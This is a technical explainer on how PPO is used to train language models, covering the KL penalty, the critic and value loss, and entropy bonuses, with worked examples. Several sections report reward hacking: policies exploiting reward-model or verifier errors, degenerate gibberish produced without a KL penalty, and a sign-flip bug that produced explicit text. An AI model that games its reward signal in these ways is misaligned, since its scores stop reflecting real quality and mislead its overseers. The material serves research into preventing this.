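The penalty subtracts $\beta$ from the reward for each nat of KL divergence, a nat being the unit when the logarithms are natural. The right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward model, so a value that suits one project may not suit another. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's text, then used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

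Even with the same $\beta$, runs with different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose the divergence and let $\beta$ vary, using this controller:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K_\beta\, e_t),$$

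with $K_\beta = 0.1$. Suppose the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 15. The relative error is 0.5, the controller cuts it to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. At 9 nats the error is −0.1 and $\beta$ falls by 1%. Since no update can change $\beta$ by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The clip in this formula limits the error signal and has nothing to do with PPO's clip on the ratio.

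The KL targets were 10 nats for cheerful continuations of a story and 6 for vividly descriptive ones, with 24 tokens per continuation. Ten nats over 24 tokens is about 0.42 per token, so in geometric mean a sampled token is about 1.5 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference model, and a whole continuation about 22,000 times as likely. So even with a penalty, the policy can drift much further from the reference model than the clip range for any single batch.

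### Runs without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues published samples from a policy trained with PPO but without the penalty. The task was to continue passages of fiction, and the reward was a classifier's estimate of the log odds that a product review is positive. All six samples, from three passages, were the same string: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The policy's mean score was about +8.0, or a 99.97% probability of being positive. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus also produced gibberish, with slightly more variety and the same mean score.

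The experiment shows that PPO's clip alone doesn't keep a language model producing natural language. It is an extreme case because the classifier had been trained to judge sentiment and nothing in the reward favored coherent text. In their story tasks, Ziegler and colleagues likewise asked people to judge only the style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the penalty was part of the definition of the task. They write that the penalty is also meant to keep the policy where the reward model is valid and to act as an entropy bonus.

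An accident in the same project showed that the penalty does little to control the direction of training. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training optimized for negative sentiment while still keeping the model close to natural language. The labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and the model soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

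For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues varied the KL coefficient $\beta$ and asked people to rate the responses. The best values were around 0.01 and 0.02, and ratings were poor at both 0 and 2. This is better evidence for ordinary use than the gibberish, because the reward model was trained on people's judgments of whole responses. Ratings were poor at 0 even though the runs had another safeguard against drift, a training term that kept the model predicting text from its pretraining data. Their standard training setup also used a clip range of 0.2.

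A larger KL penalty didn't preserve all of the model's earlier abilities. PPO had lowered scores on the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues tried to recover them with a 1.3-billion-parameter model by raising $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times their default, without the pretraining term. The drops in score remained, and the reward fell sharply. Adding a strong enough pretraining term did recover the scores. A likely reason is that the code computes the KL penalty only on responses to the PPO prompts, so it doesn't directly penalize changes in how the model handles other text.

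### Over-optimizing a reward model

Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to reduce over-optimization of the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as a regime in which raising the proxy reward, the one used in training, strictly lowers the true reward. A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, usually written by a model close to the reference model. It will score some unfamiliar responses too high, and training pushes the policy toward them.

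The clip does not prevent this. Suppose the reward model overrates responses that begin with "Certainly". The token gets a positive advantage, the clipped objective favors raising its probability by up to 20%, and the same happens in the next batch. The clip depends only on the ratio and the sign of the advantage, neither of which indicates whether the reward model's score was accurate.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for the human judges. The policy trained against a second, proxy reward model, while the gold model tracked the supposed true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the resulting law for reinforcement learning, here with $a$ and $b$ for its constants, as

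$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The constants depend on the size of the reward model and of its training set. The gold reward rises to a peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then declines. It returns to its starting level when $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. For a given reward model, the formula depends only on the divergence, so a penalty helps if it stops the policy near the peak, but stopping the training there would help just as much. The same curve also fitted the results of direct alignment algorithms, which learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model, so over-optimization is not unique to PPO.

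*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes the decline to distribution shift. If a reward model can't reproduce human preferences exactly, the version that best fits them on the original model's responses differs from the version that best fits them on the trained policy's responses. Collecting more comparisons of the original model's responses doesn't remove this difference. On this account, the penalty helps by keeping the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate.

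They tested the idea with PPO on summarization, using a one-billion-parameter model and scoring its outputs with a gold reward model. Tuning $\beta$ improved the gold score, but less than their full method, which corrects the reward model as the policy changes. In a separate test, they continued training with the same reward model and changed only the penalty's reference point, from the original model to the policy that the previous stage had produced.

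| Training method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| PPO with the usual penalty | 59.6% |
| PPO with the moved reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

The full method also moves the reference, and it retrains the reward model with extra weight on the responses that the current policy is likely to give. Most of its gain over PPO appeared when only the reference was moved. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect weakens the penalty. Each row is a single run, but the win rate of ordinary PPO in their main experiments had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over three seeds, so a difference of 7.9 points is probably not just noise. The result suggests that a penalty tied to the original model, at its default strength, can restrict the policy more than is needed to guard against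 the reward model's errors. It doesn't show whether moving the reference works better than tuning $\beta$, because they compared a tuned $\beta$ only with the full method.

### Checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. The verifier's reward doesn't become inaccurate just because the policy's style has changed, which weakens the main argument for the penalty. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes the objective as expected reward alone and calls exact checks of this kind "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy". *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also gives PPO's objective without a reference model, and regularizes divergence from the policy that generated the samples.

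Other papers keep the KL penalty. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes it as a common addition in RLVR. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) includes one to limit drift and stabilize training when data are scarce, and allows the reference to be a moving average of the policy instead of a fixed model. These reasons explain why the penalty was included, but they don't measure what it adds.

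The argument for leaving out the KL penalty depends on how accurate the verifier is. Code can pass every available test and still fail on other inputs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze a verifier that accepts all correct responses and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share $p$ of the responses and a share $q$ of those are wrong, the policy is correct $p(1-q)$ of the time. Suppose training raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 while $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The reward goes up, but the share of correct responses falls from 45% to 42%.

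They also prove that no method can use the verifier's feedback alone to guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. If the verifier accepts two responses, one correct and one wrong, the training record would be the same if the other response were the correct one. An update that makes the wrong response less likely in the first case therefore makes the correct one less likely in the second. The limit applies to regularization too, because it uses only the policy and the verifier.

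This result is about guarantees, and a KL penalty can still be useful without one. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies the probabilities of correct and wrong responses by the same factor when their rewards are equal, so their ratio stays the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model's responses to a prompt are 20% correct, 5% wrong but accepted and 75% rejected. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy's shares are about 57%, 14% and 29%. Accepted errors have nearly tripled, but they are still one in five of the accepted responses. Without the penalty, a policy that gives only accepted errors gets the same reward as one that is always correct.

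Actual training may stop well short of this optimum, as Ziegler and colleagues found after two million samples on their sentiment task. Even at the optimum, the penalty only preserves the reference model's proportions. To do better, Moya and colleagues add audits, which check some of the accepted responses for correctness. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell until a correction based on the audits reversed the trend.

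## What does the value loss teach?

The value loss, $L_t^{\text{VF}}$, trains the critic, the network that estimates the reward still to come. Every advantage is calculated using the critic's predictions. The advantages determine which tokens become more likely, while the clip and the KL penalty limit how far the policy can move. If the critic predicts wrongly, some tokens get too much credit and others too little.

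### A prediction at every token

The critic's prediction $V(s_t)$ depends on the prompt and the tokens before $a_t$, but not on $a_t$ itself. It should predict the final score minus the remaining KL penalties, averaged over the ways the old policy could complete the response from that point.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used open models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to reproduce the summarization experiments of Stiennon and colleagues. They gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that had no end-of-text marker within its 53 tokens. The critic's predictions therefore also had to reflect the chance that the policy wouldn't produce the marker.

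Huang and colleagues describe the trained critic as effectively a reward model for each token. The reward model also outputs a number at every position, but it can't score individual tokens because its training loss applies only to the output at the end-of-text marker. On one summary, a 1-billion-parameter reward model gave −4.87 at the first token, −7.04 at the fifth, −1.83 at the last word, 0.24 at the question mark after it and 0.65 at the marker, which is the only one of these numbers that is a score. Huang and colleagues found that the outputs before the marker were almost always negative for all the policies and reward models they looked at.

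### From predictions to advantages

The difference between two successive predictions measures how much a token has changed the outlook. Adding any reward that arrived with the token gives the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at token $t$, including its KL penalty, and the value after the last token is 0. Because the token determines the next state, an exact critic would make $\delta_t$ equal to the token's true advantage, with no further estimation needed.

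Real critics make mistakes, so generalized advantage estimation also counts the errors that come later in the response, with weights that shrink:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1},$$

where $T$ is the last token. Schulman and colleagues print a version of the sum for fixed-length segments in which the last exponent is $T-t+1$. With their numbering of the steps it should be $T-t-1$.

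Suppose a three-token response gets a final score of 1, with no KL penalties, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The critic predicts 0.2 from the prompt alone, 0.5 after the first token and 0.6 after the second. The calculation works backwards from the last token, whose error of $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ is also its advantage. The second token has an error of $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$ and an advantage of $0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.48$. The first has an error of $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ and an advantage of $0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.48 = 0.756$.

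| Token | Prediction before it | Reward | Temporal-difference error | Advantage | Return target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.756 | 0.956 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A KL charge of 0.01 on the first token would lower its error to 0.29 and its advantage to 0.746.

$\lambda$ determines how much the advantages rely on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, each token's advantage is its own error, which gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and each advantage is the final score minus the prediction before the token, which gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4.

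Suppose the critic had wrongly predicted 0.9 after the first token instead of 0.5. With $\lambda = 0$, the first token's advantage would jump from 0.3 to 0.7, and the policy would learn to prefer that token because of the critic's mistake. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage would stay at 0.8, and with $\lambda = 0.95$ it would rise only from 0.756 to 0.776. But a high $\lambda$ also makes the first token's advantage noisier, because it then depends on every later choice in the response. A good opening gets a low advantage whenever the policy happens to finish badly. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced the method, describes it as greatly reducing variance while adding some bias.

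Stiennon and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95, and Huang and colleagues kept that value. With $\gamma = 1$, the weight of a later error in a token's advantage halves with about every 14 tokens of distance. In a 48-token summary, the last token's error has a weight of 9% in the first token's advantage. The rest of the information about the score reaches the first tokens only through the critic's predictions, and this reliance becomes a serious difficulty in long reasoning.

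*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) recommends 0.9 after a very large set of experiments on simulated robots. At 0.9, the weight across the same 48 tokens would be under 1%. The robots received a reward at every step, so early actions could get credit before the end. The recommendation may not suit a task with one final score.

Before the advantages enter the clipped objective, the code usually whitens them by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) found this step in the code that OpenAI released with the work of Ziegler and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues use it too. If the three tokens in the example made up the whole batch, their advantages would become 1.38, −0.43 and −0.95. The second and third advantages would change sign,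 so the policy would learn to make those tokens less likely. A real batch contains thousands of tokens from hundreds of responses, so its mean is less arbitrary, but a positive whitened advantage still means that the token's advantage was above the batch average, not that the token did better than the critic expected. On simulated robots, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that whitening made little difference.

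### The return target

The value loss needs a number to compare each prediction with. The combined objective of 2017 includes a target, $V_t^{\text{targ}}$, without defining it. The usual choice is the old prediction plus the advantage before whitening,

$$V_t^{\text{targ}} = V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \hat{A}_t,$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the critic's prediction when the code computed the advantages. In the example, the targets are 0.956, 0.98 and 1.0. The first is a weighted average of the later predictions and the outcome:

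$$0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.0475 \times 0.6 + 0.9025 \times 1 = 0.956.$$

About 90% of this target comes from the score and 10% from the critic's predictions at later tokens. At $\lambda = 1$, all three targets would be exactly 1.

The plain value loss is the squared gap between prediction and target. Before the first update on a batch, the gap at each token has the same size as the unwhitened advantage. The mean squared error in the example is therefore $(0.756^2 + 0.48^2 + 0.4^2)/3 \approx 0.321$. All three predictions were too low, so the update raises them.

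A single response can't show what the right prediction is, because the same opening may lead to a high score one time and a low one another. Squared error still works as a loss because the prediction that minimizes its average is the mean of the targets. In the example of the Australian capital, three responses in ten get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The best prediction is therefore 0.3, which is the true value, and the average loss there is 0.21. Training the critic further can't reduce this loss, which comes from the policy's randomness, so a value loss well above zero doesn't prove that the critic is poor.

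If the loss used absolute errors instead of squared ones, the best prediction would be the median, which is 0. The Huber loss is a compromise, squared for small errors and linear for large ones, and engineers often use it to reduce the influence of outliers. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried it for the critic, and the Huber loss did worse than the squared error on all five of their robots.

### Clipping the value loss

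OpenAI's published PPO code doesn't use the plain loss. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared the code with the 2017 paper and listed nine additions that the paper omits or barely describes. One of them restricts how far the critic's prediction can usefully move during a batch:

$$L_t^{\text{VF,clip}} = \max\left[\left(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2,\ \left(\bar{V}_t - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2\right],$$

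$$\bar{V}_t = \text{clip}\left(V_\theta(s_t),\ V_{\text{old}}(s_t) - \epsilon_v,\ V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \epsilon_v\right).$$

The code uses the same number for $\epsilon_v$ as for the clip range of the probability ratio. This loss takes the less favorable of two errors, the larger one, just as the policy's objective takes the smaller of two gains.

For the first token in the example, the old prediction is 0.2 and the target is 0.956. With $\epsilon_v = 0.2$, the clipped prediction lies between 0 and 0.4. If the new prediction is 0.3, the plain and clipped squared errors are both 0.430, and the gradient is nonzero. If the new prediction is 0.5, the plain error is 0.208 and the clipped error is 0.309. The loss uses the larger error, which is constant because the clipped prediction is fixed at 0.4, so the gradient is zero even though the prediction is still far below its target. If updates on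 other tokens have lowered the prediction to −0.1, the plain error is 1.115 and the clipped error is 0.914. The loss then uses the plain error, and its gradient pushes the prediction back up.

The value estimates for all three tokens in the example need to move by more than 0.2, so the clipped loss on this response cannot fall below 0.143, while the plain loss could reach zero.

The argument for clipping is weaker for the value loss than for the policy. When a probability ratio moves far from 1, the old samples no longer represent the new policy well, but a return target is a fixed number that remains just as valid however far the critic moves. Clipping could still help because the targets in a batch are noisy, and a critic that fits them too closely will predict badly on the next batch.

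A clip range of 0.2 also always means a 20% change in probability for the policy, but for the critic it means 0.2 units of reward, and the size of a unit depends on the reward model. Huang and colleagues used 0.2 for both, and the scores of their 1-billion-parameter reward model had a standard deviation of about 1.7. Their critic started as a copy of the reward model, so it began with predictions like the −4.87 at the first token of the summary described above. If the right prediction was near that summary's score of 0.65, the critic's prediction had to rise by 5.52. At 0.2 per batch, this takes at least 28 iterations unless updates on other tokens speed it up. That is a small part of a run of about 1,950 iterations, but it falls at the start, when the predictions are worst.

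Engstrom and colleagues tested value clipping together with three other additions from the code: reward scaling, the initialization of the networks, and a learning rate that declines during training. They trained two simulated robots, Humanoid and Walker2d, with each of the 16 combinations, using five random seeds and choosing the best learning rate for each combination. They list reward scaling, initialization and the declining learning rate as each having a significant effect on the results, but don't list value clipping.

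Andrychowicz and colleagues found that value clipping lowered performance at every threshold they tried, and they advise against it. They trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. For each group of related settings, they drew combinations at random, trained each one with three random seeds, and compared the 95th percentile of the results under each option. The 95th percentile is roughly the performance an option reaches after about 20 attempts at tuning the other settings in the group.

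Language-model projects adopted value clipping anyway. Ziegler and colleagues used OpenAI's code with mostly default settings, and Hugging Face confirms that this code included the clipped value loss. The robotics results are a good reason to doubt that default, but they come from small critics that started from random weights and learned from rewards at every step. A critic that starts as a pretrained language model and learns mainly from one final score could respond differently to clipping, and only an experiment on text can show whether it does.

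### One network or two

Ziegler and colleagues used one network as both policy and critic by adding a value head, an output layer that turns the network's internal representation of the text into a single number. Their 774-million-parameter model represents each position with 1,280 numbers, so a linear head needs only 1,280 weights and a bias. A separate critic adds a whole network to store and train.

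The drawback of sharing is that the value loss also changes the policy. Write the prediction as $V = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the shared representation and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and bias of the head. The gradient that passes into the shared layers is then

$$\frac{\partial L^{\text{VF}}}{\partial h} = 2\left(V - V^{\text{targ}}\right) w.$$

A large error in the reward prediction produces a large change in $h$. The change improves the prediction, but it can also shift the policy's next-token probabilities, because the policy computes them from the same $h$ and the value-loss gradient has no term that limits the shift. The coefficient $c_1$ scales the effect. If the policy and critic are separate networks, the value loss changes only the critic.

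Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic completely separate parameters because, they write, updates to the value function could otherwise partially destroy the pretrained policy early in training. The risk is greatest early because the critic's errors are largest then and the policy still has everything it learned in pretraining to lose.

They also compared the two designs, and separate networks achieved clearly higher reward. However, the comparison measured reward, not people's ratings of the summaries. Part of the advantage may also come from the starting point rather than the separation, because a separate critic can start as a copy of the reward model. A shared network can't do this without giving up its start as a language model.

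Separate networks also did better on four of the five robots that Andrychowicz and colleagues tested. Those policies had no pretraining, so protecting it can't be the only benefit of separation. Another may be that the policy and the critic can differ in size. On the HalfCheetah robot, the best policies had only 16 to 32 units per layer, while the best critic had 256, and a wider critic did no harm on any robot. InstructGPT's largest policy, by contrast, was trained with a critic much smaller than the policy.

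### Where the critic starts

The critic's first predictions affect the policy before the value loss can correct them. Hugging Face found that Ziegler and colleagues initialized the weights and bias of their value head to zero, so it initially predicted 0 for every text. Their scaling of the rewards made 0 roughly the right average prediction on the first batch.

Starting $w$ at zero also keeps the value loss from changing the shared layers at the first step. The gradient into $h$ contains the factor $w$, so it is zero at that step and the value loss trains only the head. From the second step on, the value loss changes the shared layers too.

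A value model that starts by predicting 0 everywhere does not distinguish one text from another. In the three-token example, its predictions would give advantages of 0.9025, 0.95 and 1.0. Every token gets nearly the same credit, and the small differences depend only on how far each token is from the end.

A separate critic can instead start from the supervised model, with a new output layer. The supervised model represents language well but hasn't been trained to predict which responses people prefer. The reward model has, and Stiennon and colleagues started their critic from a copy of it. In preliminary experiments on instruction following, PPO was much better at raising the reward model's score when the critic started from the reward model rather than the supervised model.

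Huang and colleagues made the same choice, citing earlier work in which a critic with a good start greatly improved the policy's first gradients and reduced its drift during training. Starting from the reward model probably helps because the layers below its output already represent what separates good responses from bad ones, so the value loss has only to turn that information into predictions at earlier positions. The raw outputs are less obviously useful. In the summary quoted earlier, the output rose from −1.83 at the last word to 0.24 at the question mark. A critic that began with these numbers would assign the question mark a temporal-difference error of 2.07, about five times the 0.41 at the end-of-text marker, although a question mark hardly makes the summary that much better.

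Another way to deal with poor early predictions is to delay their effect on the policy. Baichuan 2's training did this by updating only the critic for the first 20 steps.

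## What does the entropy bonus do, and why do many language-model runs omit it?

The entropy bonus, $c_2\,S[\pi_\theta](s_t)$, depends only on the policy's own probabilities, whereas the clipped objective and the value loss depend on the rewards. The bonus raises the objective whenever the policy spreads its probability more evenly over the possible next tokens, whether or not those tokens suit the text.

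### How the bonus flattens a distribution

A language model computes a number for each token $k$ in its vocabulary, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating the entropy $S = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ with respect to one logit gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(S + \log p_k).$$

The gradient is positive for tokens with a probability below $e^{-S}$ and negative for those above it. In the example of the Australian capital, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne", this threshold is 0.41. The gradient is −0.23 for "Sydney", +0.09 for "Canberra" and +0.14 for "Melbourne". The bonus therefore pushes "Sydney" down and the other two up, but it pushes "Melbourne" up more than "Canberra", the right answer, because it takes no account of the reward.

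The entropy bonus pushes only weakly when the policy is nearly certain. At probabilities of 0.999, 0.0005 and 0.0005, the gradient for the most likely token is only −0.0076, about a thirtieth of the value for "Sydney". So the bonus is better at preventing a loss of variety than at reversing one.

In training, the bonus competes with the reward. Let $Q(a)$ be the expected reward once the policy has chosen token $a$. In a single state, the policy that maximizes the expected reward plus $c_2 S$ is

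$$\pi(a) \propto e^{Q(a)/c_2}.$$

The optimum under a KL penalty has the same form, with $\beta$ in place of $c_2$ and an extra factor for the reference model's probability. So an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every token the same probability.

### Random play and pretrained text

An agent learning an Atari game starts with random weights and presses buttons almost at random. It gets evidence only about the actions it tries. If a lucky early score leads it to prefer one button, it tries the others less often and may never find out that one of them was better. The entropy bonus keeps the agent trying the other buttons for longer, and Schulman and colleagues included it in their Atari runs with a weight of 0.01. Even outside language, the evidence for the bonus is mixed. Zheng and colleagues cite one study in which it improved exploration and a large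 robotics comparison by Andrychowicz and colleagues that found no clear evidence that it helps.

A pretrained language model already gives most of its probability to tokens that fit the text, and sampling from it already produces varied responses. For their story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues even reduced the entropy before PPO began. They divided the model's logits by 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier, to improve the quality of the samples. In the toy case, this would change the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05, and lower the entropy from 0.90 to 0.76 nats, whereas an entropy bonus would push the entropy up.

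### The effect of a large vocabulary

The number of possible actions also changes what the bonus rewards. Suppose a policy gives one action a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 evenly among the others. With $n$ actions, its entropy is

$$S = -0.9\log 0.9 - 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{n-1}.$$

Suppose a policy gives its most likely action a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining actions. Its entropy is about 0.61 nats with the 18 actions of an Atari controller, and about 1.41 nats with the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned. Moving one more percentage point from the most likely action to the others adds about 0.05 nats for Atari and 0.13 nats for GPT-2.

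Nearly all of those 50,256 other tokens are unsuitable at most points in a text. Each has a probability of only two in a million, but together they make up one in ten sampled tokens. A 24-token continuation would contain at least one of them 92% of the time, and the model would have to generate the rest of the text with that token in its context.

The formula for the best policy shows how strongly vocabulary size matters. Suppose the right token is worth more than every other token by ten times $c_2$, for instance by 0.1 when $c_2$ is 0.01. The best policy then gives it a probability of 99.9% if there are 18 actions, but only 30% if there are 50,257. Restoring 99.9% would require a margin of about 18 times $c_2$. A smaller $c_2$ would also restore it, but would weaken the bonus among the few tokens that are real alternatives.

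Shen (2025) similarly argues in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* that the bonus works in robotics and games but gives "weak to no gains" for language models, because the space of possible responses is so large and good ones are so rare. Shen's remedy computes the entropy over a smaller set of tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1, and adjusts the bonus's weight automatically. It outperformed the baselines on mathematical reasoning with several models and datasets. This result supports Shen's explanation, though the automatic weight may account for part of the gain.

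### How far the KL penalty replaces the bonus

Stiennon and colleagues share the view of Ziegler and colleagues that the KL penalty also acts as an entropy bonus. They add that it encourages exploration and deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode, meaning one narrow kind of answer. Writing out the penalty for one state shows how far this is true:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\, S[\pi] + \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a).$$

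The first term is an entropy bonus with weight $\beta$. The second, $-\beta$ times the cross-entropy, penalizes the policy for choosing tokens that are unlikely under the reference model. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the reference model gives it one in a million. For this token, the entropy term contributes $+0.046\beta$ and the cross-entropy term contributes $-0.138\beta$, a net penalty. If the reference model instead gives the token a probability of 0.1, the cross-entropy term contributes only $-0.023\beta$, and the net contribution is positive.

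The KL penalty therefore encourages variety among tokens that the reference model finds likely, and it discourages the thousands of unsuitable tokens that a plain entropy bonus would make more likely. If the policy is more spread out than the reference model, however, the penalty lowers the policy's entropy instead of raising it.

It also doesn't strongly deter collapse when $\beta$ is small. Even at $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy in the toy case answers "Canberra" more than 99.9% of the time.

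The substitution doesn't work in the other direction, as the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got with only an entropy bonus shows.

### Two experiments with an explicit bonus

Zheng and colleagues added an entropy bonus to a PPO setup that normally converged when training a 7-billion-parameter model on dialogue. They gave the bonus a weight of 0.01 and tried limiting it with a threshold, because the optimizer otherwise tends to maximize the entropy. The threshold needed careful tuning, and a change of only 10% made training fail. With the right settings, the bonus kept training stable for longer, but it had no obvious advantage over a KL penalty, so they recommend the penalty. Their training curves show that the bonus is fragile in this setting, but don't rule out that it can work.

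Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, used an entropy weight of 0.04, four times as large, without such a failure. In their puzzles, a model must reach a target number by arithmetic, for instance by making 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6. They trained a model of 124 million parameters from scratch on example puzzles, then trained it further with PPO and no KL penalty. When a program checked the answers, accuracy rose steadily on both the kinds of puzzle used in training and new kinds.

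The task probably made the bonus safer. A correct solution earned 1, a wrong one in the right format 0.1, and anything else 0. A wrong token in an otherwise correct solution therefore lowered the reward by at least 0.9. That is more than 22 times the entropy weight, enough to outweigh the entropy gained by spreading probability over even 50,000 alternatives. In a dialogue, one odd word may barely change the reward model's score. Zhang and colleagues didn't publish a comparison without the bonus, so their result shows only that PPO can work with it.

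The bonus also failed to protect against errors in a learned reward model. When such a model replaced the checker, accuracy improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. Late in training, the policy tended to repeat certain wrong answers that the reward model scored fairly high.

### Entropy collapse in reasoning training

Many runs that train on problems with checkable answers leave out the KL penalty, and with it the entropy term it contains. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits the penalty on the grounds that its effect on reasoning is often negligible or counterproductive. Without the penalty, entropy often falls to almost zero early in training, a pattern known as entropy collapse. The policy then gives nearly the same response to a problem each time and rarely finds a new way to solve it. The same paper cites evidence that sampling at a higher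 temperature delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a formula to the relation between entropy $H$ and test performance $R$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of $b - a$ at zero entropy. According to a 2025 summary of *The Entropy Mechanism*, the experiments covered eleven models from four families and three training algorithms, all without a KL penalty. After 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. The formula gives almost the same figure. For example, if entropy starts at 0.37 nats, a 73% fall should bring 76% of the gain.

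Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy trades entropy for performance and stops improving when the entropy runs out. But their formula relating the two describes runs in which nobody intervened to control entropy. Entropy falls and performance rises during those runs, so a close fit doesn't show that one causes the other.

In an experiment by Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), reported in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, a model improved without a lasting loss of entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with GRPO and added a bonus to keep its entropy at the level measured before training, about 0.37 nats. The bonus was active only while entropy was below this target, and its weight rose by a fixed step at each update below the target and fell by the same step otherwise. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered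 and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and passed that of the run without a bonus.

### Which updates lower the entropy

Rewarding a token doesn't always lower the entropy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out the effect of a single update. Let $d_k = p_k(S + \log p_k)$, which is the entropy gradient above with its sign reversed. If the update comes from a sampled token $k$, the entropy at that position changes by approximately

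$$\Delta S \approx -\alpha\left(d_k - \sum_i p_i d_i\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate times the probability ratio times the advantage. A positive advantage lowers the entropy if $d_k$ is above the policy's average, and raises it if $d_k$ is below.

In the toy case, rewarding "Canberra" at a probability of 0.3 widens the distribution, changing the entropy by about $+0.19\alpha$. Once the probabilities have moved to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, "Canberra" is the most likely option, and rewarding it again narrows the distribution, changing the entropy by about $-0.07\alpha$.

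The expression in brackets averages to zero over tokens that the current policy samples, so entropy drifts in one direction only if the advantages are correlated with that expression. In a similar analysis by Cui and colleagues, entropy falls when high-probability tokens tend to have high advantages. They found that the covariance between probability and advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training. A likely reason is that a model's correct answers consist largely of tokens to which it already assigned high probability.

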